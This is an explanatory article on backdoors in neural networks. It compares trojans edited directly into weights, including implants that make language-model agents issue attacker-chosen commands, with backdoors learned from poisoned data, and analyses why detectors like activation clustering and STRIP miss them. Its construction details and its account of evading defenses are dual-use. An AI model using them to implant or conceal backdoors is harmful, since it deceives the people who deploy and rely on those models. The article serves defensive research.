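# Why backdoor defenses built for poisoned training miss trojans written into model weights

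## Learned backdoors, implanted trojans and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor, or trojan, in a neural network is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every ordinary sign correctly but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a certain yellow sticker on it. The model's owner has no reason to test it with that sticker, so they find nothing wrong.

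Most research on backdoors since 2017 has assumed that the attacker adds training examples that carry a trigger, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with an answer the attacker chose. Most defenses assume the same. But an attacker can also edit the weights of a trained network directly. Whether a defense still works then depends on what it inspects and on what its designers assumed about how the backdoor got there.

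### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its activation. A common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A saved copy of all the weights and biases is called a checkpoint.

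A gradient measures how much a quantity, usually the network's error, changes when a weight or an input pixel changes slightly. Training computes the gradient of the error over many examples and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If a ReLU neuron's sum is below zero, a small change leaves its output at zero. The gradient through that neuron is therefore also zero, so training on such inputs does not change its incoming weights.

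A single neuron can express a logical condition. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The sum is 1 when both inputs are 1 and zero or less otherwise, so after the ReLU the neuron is active only when both inputs are 1. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) similarly build "and", "or" and "not" from single neurons in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, and argue that an attacker can combine them to form any malicious rule.

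### The trigger formula and the two measures of success

For an image x, Hong and colleagues write the version with the trigger as

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Here Δ is the pattern and m is the mask, an array with a 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the original image where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Many of their triggers were 4×4-pixel squares in the lower right corner. On a 32×32 image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such a trigger covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels. The attacker wants the model to assign x' to a chosen target class, whatever x shows.

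Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, use a more general formula in which the trigger can be partly transparent, so a faint pattern may cover the whole picture. Their mask also uses the opposite convention, with a 1 wherever the image stays untouched, so anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check which one applies. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, studied agents, systems in which a language model issues commands to a computer. Because text has no pixels, their triggers are ordinary strings, such as a date or a server name, that appear somewhere in the text the model processes.

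Two metrics measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Papers define the attack success rate differently. Truong and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, since the trigger changes nothing there, while Hong and colleagues define the rate over test images generally. On a balanced ten-class task, a flawless model with no backdoor would score 0% if target-class images are excluded and 10% if they are included.

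Accuracy on clean inputs is a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. In experiments by Truong and colleagues (2020), the choice of trigger greatly affected the attack success rate but hardly affected accuracy. In later work on a language model, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters so that a trigger produced a fixed marker word. On eight reference prompts, the altered and original models had the same most likely next token at every position checked. Eight prompts are a small sample, and Tanveer does not claim that the models agree on all harmless inputs, but the result shows that a spot check would have revealed little.

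Defenses are also judged by both attack success rate and clean accuracy, because removing a backdoor doesn't help if it ruins the model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and re-ran some of the methods. On ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, only one of those methods combined a near-zero attack success rate with high clean accuracy. The others left the backdoor working or brought clean accuracy close to zero.

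### Poisoned training and direct editing

An attacker who works through training can tamper with the data or the code. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples that contain the trigger, usually labeled as the target class, and ordinary training on these examples creates the backdoor. Some attackers leave the labels correct so that a person checking them finds no mistake. In code poisoning, the attacker alters the training program so that it produces a backdoored model from clean data.

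Either way, gradient-based training produces the backdoor. The attacker picks the trigger and the target class, but training determines which neurons carry the signal and how strongly. This training tends to leave regularities that defenders learned to look for.

Direct editing implants a backdoor without training. Hong and colleagues started from trained image classifiers, used between 50 and 250 clean samples to find neurons they could alter with little loss of accuracy, and changed weights so that the trigger's signal travels through those neurons to the target class. In their 2021 experiments, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) introduced DFBA, which needs no data. It uses one neuron in each layer before the output, stays inactive on nearly all clean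 inputs, and reached a 100% success rate with an accuracy loss below 3%.

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues applied the approach to current language-model agents. They edited seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model and made it issue a command of their choice in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where an edit to six neurons, fitted on 23 examples, worked 51% of the time, and reaching 83.7% took about 2,400 examples.

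The two routes overlap somewhat, because implanting a trojan can involve some training. Zeng and colleagues can compute the edited weights with a formula, but for their best results they refine those weights with a few hundred steps of gradient descent on examples with and without the trigger. An implant still differs from a learned backdoor because the attacker changes a finished model, so the original training set and training run can be free of tampering. Any examples the attacker used stay on the attacker's machine.

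### Where an edited model enters the supply chain

Hong and colleagues describe three situations in which someone could edit a model before it reaches its user.

One possible attacker is a dishonest training service, which receives a customer's data and specifications and returns a model. The service can train the model honestly and then edit its weights to add a trojan. It can even hire an honest provider to do the training and edit the model before returning it to the customer. The customer still has the training set, but it is the customer's own data and contains nothing suspicious.

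An attacker can also download a model from a public collection, edit it and upload it again. Cao and colleagues point out that the original provider may never have released the training data, for instance because they were private photographs of faces, which would leave anyone who downloads the edited copy with no training set to examine. Edited copies have become easy to hide because, as Zeng and colleagues note, users of open language models often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub instead of the original release. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, helps only if the expected value comes from a trustworthy source. Tanveer points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious file gives no information about how the model behaves.

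In the remaining case, the attacker is an employee with write access to the weights before deployment. The company is better placed to detect a trojan than a stranger who downloads the model, because it may have the training data, logs and earlier checkpoints. It can compare the deployed weights with an older copy, provided the employee did not have access to that copy too.

### What each kind of defense inspects

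For weight edits, it is more useful to sort defenses by what the defender inspects. Surveys usually sort them by when they run. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defenses for time-series forecasting, divides them into methods that act before training, during training, after training and at inference.

| What the defender inspects | What the defender must hold | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training set; for some methods also control of the training run | Look for examples that stand apart from others with the same label |
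| Behavior of the finished model | The model and usually some clean inputs; often access to activations and gradients | Search for a pattern that sends many inputs to one class |
| Weights | The checkpoint file; for a comparison, also a trusted copy | Look for unusual values, or subtract one file from the other |
| Inputs at run time | The live inputs and the means to query the model | Disturb an input and check whether the prediction is oddly stable |

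Methods in the top row suit a defender who trains the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes this defender, who has the data and controls the training process, from one who receives a trained model and can only examine its parameters. The paper assumes that both know what kind of behavior the attacker wanted, such as bypassing a model's safety rules, but a real recipient may not know this.

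The literature usually assumes that the defender receives a finished model. Nearly 60% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on finished models, while 33% act during training. *MM-BD* (2022) describes the defender as a user of the classifier who has no access to the training set. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) assumes the defender has the suspect model and, optionally, a small clean dataset. Though listed as optional, the dataset is important because many behavioral tests need inputs to run the model on. Abad and colleagues object that many methods assume clean examples from the original training data, which someone downloading a model from a hub does not have. It is fairer to assume that the defender has new examples of the same general kind.

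Some methods repair the model instead of checking it for a backdoor. A defender can prune neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, or train the model further on clean data to try to overwrite the backdoor. These methods belong with the behavioral tests because they also depend on how the model responds to clean inputs.

A defender can inspect a model's weights with only the file and no inputs. Tanveer explains that a trusted checkpoint for comparison helps a great deal because it lets the defender measure the differences directly. Without one, the defender has to judge whether the weights look unusual for a model nobody has seen in its clean state.

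Unlike the other defenses, run-time checks can find something only once a triggered input arrives, so they cannot clear a model before deployment. But they depend on the trigger's effect rather than its origin, so in principle they could catch an implant as readily as a learned backdoor, provided the trigger behaves as the check assumes. A filter for strange-looking text, for example, would probably miss a trigger that is an ordinary server name.

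### From "no trace" to "no backdoor"

A defender who declares a model clean nearly always reasons that backdoored models show a certain trace, that the test would reveal it, and that the test found none, so the model has no backdoor. This reasoning is sound if every backdoor leaves that trace. But the evidence for this usually comes from backdoors created by poisoned training, and backdoors made another way may not leave the same trace.

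*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Every working detector of poisoned examples therefore relies on such an assumption, often an unstated one. This is consistent with experiments by Abad and colleagues (2025), in which the performance of many defenses changed sharply with the dataset and the type of network.

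A test can miss an implant for quite different reasons, and published failures are easy to misread if one lumps them together.

A scan of the training set cannot find an edit that someone made to the weights after training ended. Even if the scan's result is correct for the data, it has no bearing on the weights. Hong and colleagues therefore did not run such defenses against their implants. Improving the scan would not help, so the defender has to examine something other than the training data.

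In other cases the test examines the right object, but the trace it looks for is absent. Cao and colleagues proved in 2024 that if none of the defender's inputs activates the neurons implanted by DFBA, any test that uses only the model's outputs on those inputs gives the same verdict as it would with those neurons removed. Removing them leaves a clean model. The proof does not address whether inspecting the weights could expose the implant. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2026 that a detector working without a clean reference flagged 91.4% of their own edited checkpoints, which carried a different implant, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of unedited ones.

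A defense can also fail because the attacker knows the test and has changed the attack to get past it. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, searches for a small pattern that pushes almost every input into one class. Hong and colleagues got around it in 2021 by using a larger trigger, or by accepting a somewhat lower success rate. An attacker who poisons training data can choose a larger trigger too, so we learn little about weight editing from this failure. We would learn much more if a defense missed a backdoor made by someone who had never heard of it. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a defense failed because the attacker adapted or because weight editing doesn't leave the trace it looks for. Hong and colleagues deliberately avoided filters that pruning would remove, which is adaptation, and the resulting implant lacks the trace that pruning relies on. They doubt that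 any defense can stop every backdoor once attackers adapt in this way. Only about 58% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed in 2025 came with any consideration of an adaptive attacker.

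## How an implanted trojan stays inactive on clean inputs

Behavioral tests mostly run a suspect model on clean inputs, so their ability to find a backdoor depends on how its neurons respond when the trigger is absent. These neurons form a chain, called the backdoor path, that carries the trigger's signal from the input to the target class. In Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoor, the neurons respond much more strongly to triggered inputs than to clean ones. In DFBA, Cao and colleagues' data-free backdoor, the neurons output exactly zero on almost every clean input.

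### A wider gap in little-used neurons

A trained network usually has neurons that respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns, rather than to recognizable things such as wheels or faces, and contribute little to its answers. Hong and colleagues looked for these neurons by setting the output of one neuron at a time to zero and measuring how much accuracy fell. They did the same with filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position in an image. They could alter any one of about 90% of the filters and lose less than 5% accuracy.

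A little-used neuron may already respond slightly differently to images with and without the trigger. But its activations on the two kinds of image overlap, so if the attacker connected it to the target class as it is, the model would misclassify many clean images. The attacker therefore changes weights to increase the separation between the activations. Hong and colleagues measured this separation by fitting one bell curve to the neuron's activations on clean inputs and another to its activations on triggered inputs, and aimed for a value above 0.99. The value is one minus the area where the curves overlap, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

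Hong and colleagues also lower the biases of the altered neurons, so that most clean inputs give a sum below zero and the ReLU outputs zero. They call this the guard bias, and it is meant to keep later training on clean data from undoing the edit. The resulting clean activations are "mostly zeros", so some clean inputs still activate the neurons. They set the cutoff roughly one to three standard deviations above the average clean activation. If clean activations were normally distributed, about 16% of clean inputs would still activate the neuron with the cutoff at one standard deviation, and about 0.1% at three. A defender who runs enough clean inputs through a handcrafted model should therefore sometimes see the altered neurons fire.

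In 2021, Hong and colleagues reported that trojans edited into a model's weights had a success rate of at least 96% and reduced accuracy by about three points or less. These results are close to those of poisoned training. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with a checkerboard trigger had 91% accuracy and 97% attack success after editing, compared with 91% and 98% after poisoning. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a simpler network with a square trigger did better after editing (81% accuracy and 96% attack success) than after poisoning (74% and 93%).

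When Cao and colleagues repeated the handcrafted attack on a small digit classifier in 2024, its success rate was slightly lower, at 94.6%, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.3%. They were comparing the attack with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it, but the results are broadly similar.

### A switch made from four pixels

DFBA uses one neuron per layer, and the first acts as a switch. Its weights are zero for every pixel outside the trigger's area, so the rest of the image has no effect on it.

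A toy version needs only four pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Give the switch weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and a bias of −1.9:

s(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 1.9)

Suppose the trigger is (1, 1, 0, 0), two white pixels followed by two black ones. The sum is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 − 1.9 = 0.1, so the switch outputs 0.1. For a clean input of (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4), the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 1.9 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

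We can see why the switch is so selective by rewriting the sum as

0.1 − [(1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + x₃ + x₄]

The square brackets contain the total distance between the input and the trigger. The switch opens only if this distance is less than 0.1. The clean input above has a distance of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6, so the switch stays closed.

This works because DFBA sets each trigger pixel to its highest possible value where the switch's weight is positive and its lowest where the weight is negative. Any change to these pixels therefore makes the sum smaller. If the trigger contained a gray pixel with a positive weight, an image with a brighter pixel there could make up for a mismatch elsewhere.

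Each later neuron on the path takes its input only from the previous one and multiplies it by a fixed factor. With DFBA's default settings, a signal of 0.1 grows to about 100 through the network. The last set of weights then raises the target class's score and lowers all the others. If the switch outputs zero, every later neuron on the path also outputs zero, so the path doesn't change any class's score.

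### The chance of opening the switch by accident

Suppose that each of the four pixels is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The four distances from the trigger are then uniform between 0 and 1 too. The probability that they add up to less than 0.1 is

0.1⁴ / 4! = 0.0001 / 24 ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. Larger triggers make an accidental match much less likely, because more pixels have to agree at once.

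Cao and colleagues give an upper bound for the same situation with a trigger of any size. For the toy switch, their bound would be about 67 in a million, 16 times the exact figure, because it allows each pixel to differ from the trigger in both directions, although a pixel already at 0 or 1 can only move one way. For a 4×4 trigger, with weights of size 1 and a switch that outputs 1 on the trigger, the bound is about 3 in a billion.

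Pixels in real images aren't independent or uniformly distributed. Many images contain areas of pure black or pure white, and neighboring pixels tend to be alike. Suppose the toy switch's first two pixels lie directly above the other two. Its trigger is then a white strip above a black one, and the lower edge of a white pen stroke on a black background would match it exactly. If each pixel were independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance of a match would be 1 in 16 instead of 4 in a million.

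Hong and colleagues had planned to use a solid white square as the trigger, but some SVHN images already have a white lower right corner, so they used a blue square for that dataset.

In a convolutional network, the switch is a filter, and a clean image turns it on if any part of the image resembles the trigger. A 2×2 filter fits into a 32×32 image in 961 positions, so the toy switch's chance of an accidental match could rise to about 0.4% per image, even with uniformly distributed pixel values. For the same reason, the attacker doesn't need to put the trigger in a fixed place. When Cao and colleagues moved it, the attack still worked every time.

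The formula therefore shows why a switch can be selective. It can't predict how often ordinary photographs will activate one, so we have to measure that by running the model on real images.

### What silence guarantees

Cao and colleagues state the condition for silence in their Lemma 1. Let wₙ be the switch's weight for pixel n, δₙ the trigger's value at that pixel, and λ the switch's output on a triggered input. A clean input x cannot activate the switch if

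Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| ≥ λ

where the sum covers the pixels in the trigger's area. This is the toy calculation with general weights. The left side is the weighted distance from the trigger, and λ is 0.1 in the toy example, as it is in DFBA's default settings. A larger λ makes the switch less selective. In their experiments on handwritten digits, accuracy fell once λ was large enough for clean images to open the switch, because the model then assigned those images to the target class.

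By their Theorem 1, if an input does not activate the backdoor path, the backdoored model gives the same output as a model with that path removed. The proof is that a neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to any sum in the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights are, so deleting it does not change the result.

A test based on the model's outputs, gradients or further training can therefore miss DFBA if none of the test's inputs opens the switch. However, in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) removed DFBA from a CIFAR-10 model with pruning and with ordinary further training, contrary to what Cao and colleagues had reported.

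The theorem applies to one input at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the trojan stays hidden from a defender who happens to try an input close enough to the trigger. It also compares the backdoored model with the pruned model. The original model may give different answers, because the neurons on the path contributed to its output before the attacker took them over.

The equality also requires exact zeros, which ReLU provides but some other activation functions do not. GELU, a smoother alternative, turns most negative sums into small negative numbers, so a path built from GELU neurons would rarely output exactly zero. Cao and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the model's answers because GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, but they did not test this. They also left transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work. *Quiet Triggers, Loud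 Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten backdoor attacks but left DFBA out of its transformer tests because no version existed for that architecture.

### How often the switch opened, and what it cost

Cao and colleagues counted how many test images activated the path in ten models. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and GTSRB (traffic signs).

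| Dataset and network | Accuracy before editing | Accuracy after editing | Clean images that activated the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 96.49% | 95.51% | 0 of 10,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.03% | 99.01% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 81.30% | 81.01% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 90.09% | 89.55% | 1 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 92.22% | 91.67% | 0 of 10,000 |
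| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% | 0 of 10,000 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 95.83% | 95.76% | 0 of 12,630 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% | 0 of 12,630 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% | 0 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% | 0 of 50,000 |

Every triggered image activated the path, which accounts for the 100% success rate. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on eight of the models and by 2.6 to 2.7 points on the two ImageNet models.

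Even with no activations among 10,000 images, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The images came from the standard test sets, and pictures with more pure black and white, such as diagrams or scanned text, might open a switch more often.

None of the 50,000 clean ImageNet images activated the trojan's path, so by Theorem 1, the edited model behaves on them exactly like a model without the neurons on that path. The entire drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing those neurons' original function. Cao and colleagues have no data for identifying unimportant neurons, so they choose neurons largely at random, which they suspect does more harm on a complex task like ImageNet. Hong and colleagues can avoid some of this damage because they have a few clean samples for testing neurons.

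Tajalli and colleagues tested DFBA independently in 2026, using ResNet-18 on four datasets, and it again succeeded on 100% of triggered images. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and by about 3.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The second loss is slightly larger than the "less than 3%" in the original paper, but it fits the pattern of larger losses on harder tasks.

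Keeping the path completely inactive on clean inputs also has a drawback for the attacker, because a first-layer neuron that never fires on clean data can look suspicious. Cao and colleagues therefore describe versions of DFBA that lack this property. In one, clean inputs activate the path too, but triggered inputs activate it much more strongly. In another, the path's first filter had a higher average activation on CIFAR-10 training images than many ordinary filters did, and the attack still succeeded every time with an accuracy loss below 1%. They didn't make this version their main design because it weakens the theoretical guarantees. The proofs cover only the version that stays inactive on clean inputs, and the evidence for the others is experimental, so the support for a claim about DFBA depends on which version it concerns.

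### A form that training finds and a form that an attacker picks

A backdoor created by gradient descent may respond to more than the trigger the attacker intended. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, constructed several alternative triggers for poisoned classifiers without access to the original trigger or the training data. They concluded that anyone with access to such a classifier can attack it, not only the person who poisoned it.

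In 2021, Hong and colleagues applied the same reconstruction method to their own handcrafted implants and to poisoned models. For the simplest networks, which had no convolutional layers, patterns reconstructed from poisoned models sent 44% to 97% of test images to the target class. Patterns from handcrafted models sent 13% to 19%, not far above the 10% expected from a pattern with no effect. The difference was smaller for convolutional networks. On SVHN, the figures were 44% to 47% for poisoned models and 20% to 23% for handcrafted ones, and on CIFAR-10 they were almost the same. Poisoned training therefore often creates extra triggers, but not always.

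They found another side effect of poisoning using adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. Poisoned models tended to misclassify these inputs as the target class, but handcrafted models did not. No later study appears to have repeated either comparison with handcrafted models.

An attacker who edits weights can directly set much of what gradient descent would otherwise determine. In DFBA, the attacker decides how many neurons carry the signal, how closely an input must match the trigger, and how much the signal grows in each layer. The attacker can also fit the trigger to the network, whereas someone who only adds training examples must choose a trigger before the final weights exist. DFBA derives the trigger's pixel values from the switch's weights. For deeper networks, Hong and colleagues first adjusted the trigger until it produced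 a large difference at a chosen layer, then edited the later layers.

### Poisoned models can have nearly silent paths too

A path that stays inactive on clean inputs doesn't prove that someone edited the weights. A poisoned training set contains many clean images with correct labels. If a neuron that raises the target class's score fires on these images, the model misclassifies some of them, and gradient descent reduces the neuron's response to them. Training can therefore produce neurons that rarely fire without the trigger, and defenses that prune inactive neurons rely on this. But nothing in ordinary training forces the response to be exactly zero once the mistakes are gone, or confines the backdoor to one neuron per layer.

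Poisoned training can create a wide gap between clean and triggered activations. *UNIT* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors, tested CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In the poisoned models, the neurons responsible for the backdoor had much higher activations on triggered images than on clean ones. In a clean model, the two sets of activations were indistinguishable.

Xu and Koffas found a similar pattern in 2025 across a range of attacks. They measured how much adding the trigger to an image changes each neuron's output on average. Some neurons in backdoored models had much higher values than any in a clean model. A neuron with a high value could still fire moderately on clean images, because the measurement captures only the difference between its clean and triggered outputs. The measurement also requires the trigger, so a defender who hasn't found it can't use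 this method.

DFBA goes much further in the same direction. When Tajalli and colleagues measured the largest such change in the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models, DFBA's value was 413, while those of nine other attacks ranged from about 2 to 14. But the size of the difference depends on the network and the measure. On VGG16, DFBA's value was 5.7, compared with 1.4 for the poisoning attack Narcissus. Another measure also accounts for each channel's influence on later layers and averages over all channels. On that measure, DFBA had a lower value on ResNet-18 than BadNets, one of the earliest and simplest poisoning attacks, because DFBA concentrates the backdoor in a single channel.

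An attacker who controls the training program, and not just the data, can also influence the backdoor's form. Xu and Koffas demonstrated this with an attack called Grond. After each pass through the training data, Grond finds the channels that could amplify a signal unusually strongly and replaces their weights with the layer's average. Over time this spreads the backdoor across many neurons instead of concentrating it in a few conspicuous places. The attacker still depends on gradient descent to learn the backdoor, and so has more control than someone who can only poison data but less than someone who can edit the finished weights.

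The reasoning behind Theorem 1 would also apply to a learned backdoor. If poisoned training produced a group of neurons that output exactly zero on all of a defender's inputs, removing them would not change the model's outputs on those inputs. But the pruned model might not be clean, because other neurons that respond to clean inputs could carry part of the trigger's signal. With DFBA, the attacker starts from a clean model and knows that the path contains the whole backdoor. The attacker can also work out from the weights which inputs will leave the path inactive, whereas someone who poisons the data can find this out only after training, and only with access to the trained model.

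## Activation clustering and the assumption that poisoned examples exist

Activation clustering tests training data by running it through a model and checking whether any class contains two groups of examples that activate the network differently. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* for organizations that train models on data from crowdworkers, customers or other sources they can't fully trust. They assume an attacker who can change some training examples and labels but not the training process or the finished model. An implanted trojan falls outside that setting, so a clean result on someone else's model may not rule one out.

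### How a poisoned class splits in two

Suppose poisoned training has taught a model to classify stop signs with a sticky note as speed-limit signs. The model gives these the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it detects the features of a stop sign plus the note instead of the features of a speed-limit sign. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the last hidden layer, just before the class scores.

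The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and groups the examples by label. Distances between examples become less informative when each example has a very large number of activations, so the defender uses independent component analysis to reduce them to about ten numbers per example. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters by assigning every example to the nearer of two centers and adjusting the centers until the clusters stop changing.

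K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to judge whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest check is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, whereas a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer the examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A score near zero means two clusters describe the class poorly.

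In the slowest check, exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. The defender then divides the number that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. This ratio should be well above 1 for a clean cluster. It should be near zero for poisoned stop signs, because the new model classifies them as stop signs.

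Chen and colleagues compared poisoned and clean versions of ten classes, drawn from handwritten digits, road signs and movie reviews:

| Check | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reclassification ratio | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Only reclassification left a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes. The cluster-size ranges almost touch because 30% of one road-sign class was poisoned, so it split about as unevenly as the most uneven clean classes.

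The clustering itself was very accurate in these 2018 experiments. With 10% poison in each digit class, it put 99.97% of the examples in the correct cluster, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. For road signs and for reviews that ended in the made-up signature "travelerthehorse", accuracy was 100%. Accuracy was still about 99.9% when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, so ordinary variety within a class barely affected it. Later work found cases where the method fails, both with subtler triggers and with backdoors that nobody planted.

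### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a second test of the same kind, which also uses the internal activations of all examples with one label. The defender finds the direction in which these activations vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. If poisoned examples form a small group far from the rest, they tend to get the highest scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on what remains.

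Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, μ_D and μ_W the average activations of honest and poisoned examples, and σ² an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The method can separate the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

With 10% poison, the condition requires the averages to be at least √60 ≈ 7.7σ apart, and with 5%, at least 11σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with smaller gaps. But the formula only makes sense if the poisoned fraction ε is greater than zero, because without poisoned examples there is no second group to find.

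In their 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. One removal step usually eliminated all or nearly all of them. In the worst reported case for their main network, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate. The procedure still begins with training a model on the suspect dataset.

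### What a clean scan leaves open

A defender who uses either method to declare a model clean assumes that they have the model's training set, that the set contains examples with the trigger, and that those examples activate the network differently from clean examples with the same label.

A careful poisoner can defeat the method by making the activations of poisoned examples similar to those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that show no visible trigger and carry plausible labels. In a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, spectral signatures flagged 135 images but in most trials caught none of the poisoned ones, even though the poisoned class was known in advance. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also warns that clustering separates poisoned and clean examples poorly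 when the trigger is very subtle, such as a single pixel. A better measurement of the activations might still expose the poison in these cases, because the poison is in the data.

With an implanted trojan, the training set contains no triggered examples, so a scan that finds none is correct but provides no evidence about the weights. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an attacker who acts after training "naturally" evades such defenses, without having to adapt.

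A customer of a dishonest training service could run the training set through the returned model instead of training a new one. But if no training image activates DFBA's backdoor path, the clusters would still look like those of a clean model. With a handcrafted backdoor, some clean images may activate the backdoor neurons, but those images would still be correctly labeled.

Retraining from random starting weights eliminates an implant, which can make these defenses look more effective than they are. Tran and colleagues' procedure ends with this step, so a customer who follows it discards the edited model, and the trojan with it, whether or not the scan found anything. But a customer who can train a model from scratch has little need for the service that supplied the edited one.

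### Strong separation, but no triggered inputs

Given a mixed set of clean and triggered images, clustering would probably separate the two for both Hong and colleagues' handcrafted attack and DFBA. The handcrafted attack aims for a separation of at least 0.99 between a neuron's clean and triggered activations. If both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, their centers are at least 5.2 standard deviations apart. Three such neurons, varying independently, would separate the groups by about 8.9 standard deviations. That exceeds the 7.7 that Tran and colleagues' condition requires with 10% triggered examples, provided nothing else in the layer varies more. DFBA's last hidden neuron outputs about 100 on triggered inputs and zero on nearly all clean ones. The prediction that clustering would work rests on these figures, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on either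 implant.

Having triggered inputs is not always enough for activation clustering to detect a backdoor made without poison, though. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied triggers that happen to work on models nobody attacked. The experiments supplied activation clustering with triggered images, but the silhouette scores failed to distinguish sets containing them from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. An implant with a wide gap should be an easier case.

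Those triggered inputs are hard to get in practice. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *STRIP* that an attacker is very unlikely to supply triggered samples with a trojaned model. So the defender may have to look for the trigger among live inputs.

### STRIP and suspiciously stable predictions

STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) checks one input at a time. The defender blends copies of the incoming image with different clean images and runs the model on each blend. Blending an ordinary picture of an 8 with a 3 or a 5 should make the model's prediction less certain. If the picture contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model keeps predicting the target class with high confidence.

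Gao and colleagues measure this with entropy. If y_ni is the probability that the model assigns to class i for copy n, the input's score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ y_ni log₂ y_ni

With ten classes, H ranges from 0, when the model is certain about every copy, to about 3.32, when it assigns all classes equal probability. To set a threshold, the defender computes H for clean inputs, fits a bell curve to the values and chooses the point below which, say, 1% of clean inputs would fall. Any input with a lower score is flagged. The test is meant to detect a prediction that doesn't change, but the formula averages each copy's uncertainty separately, so a model that predicted a different class for every copy with certainty would also score zero.

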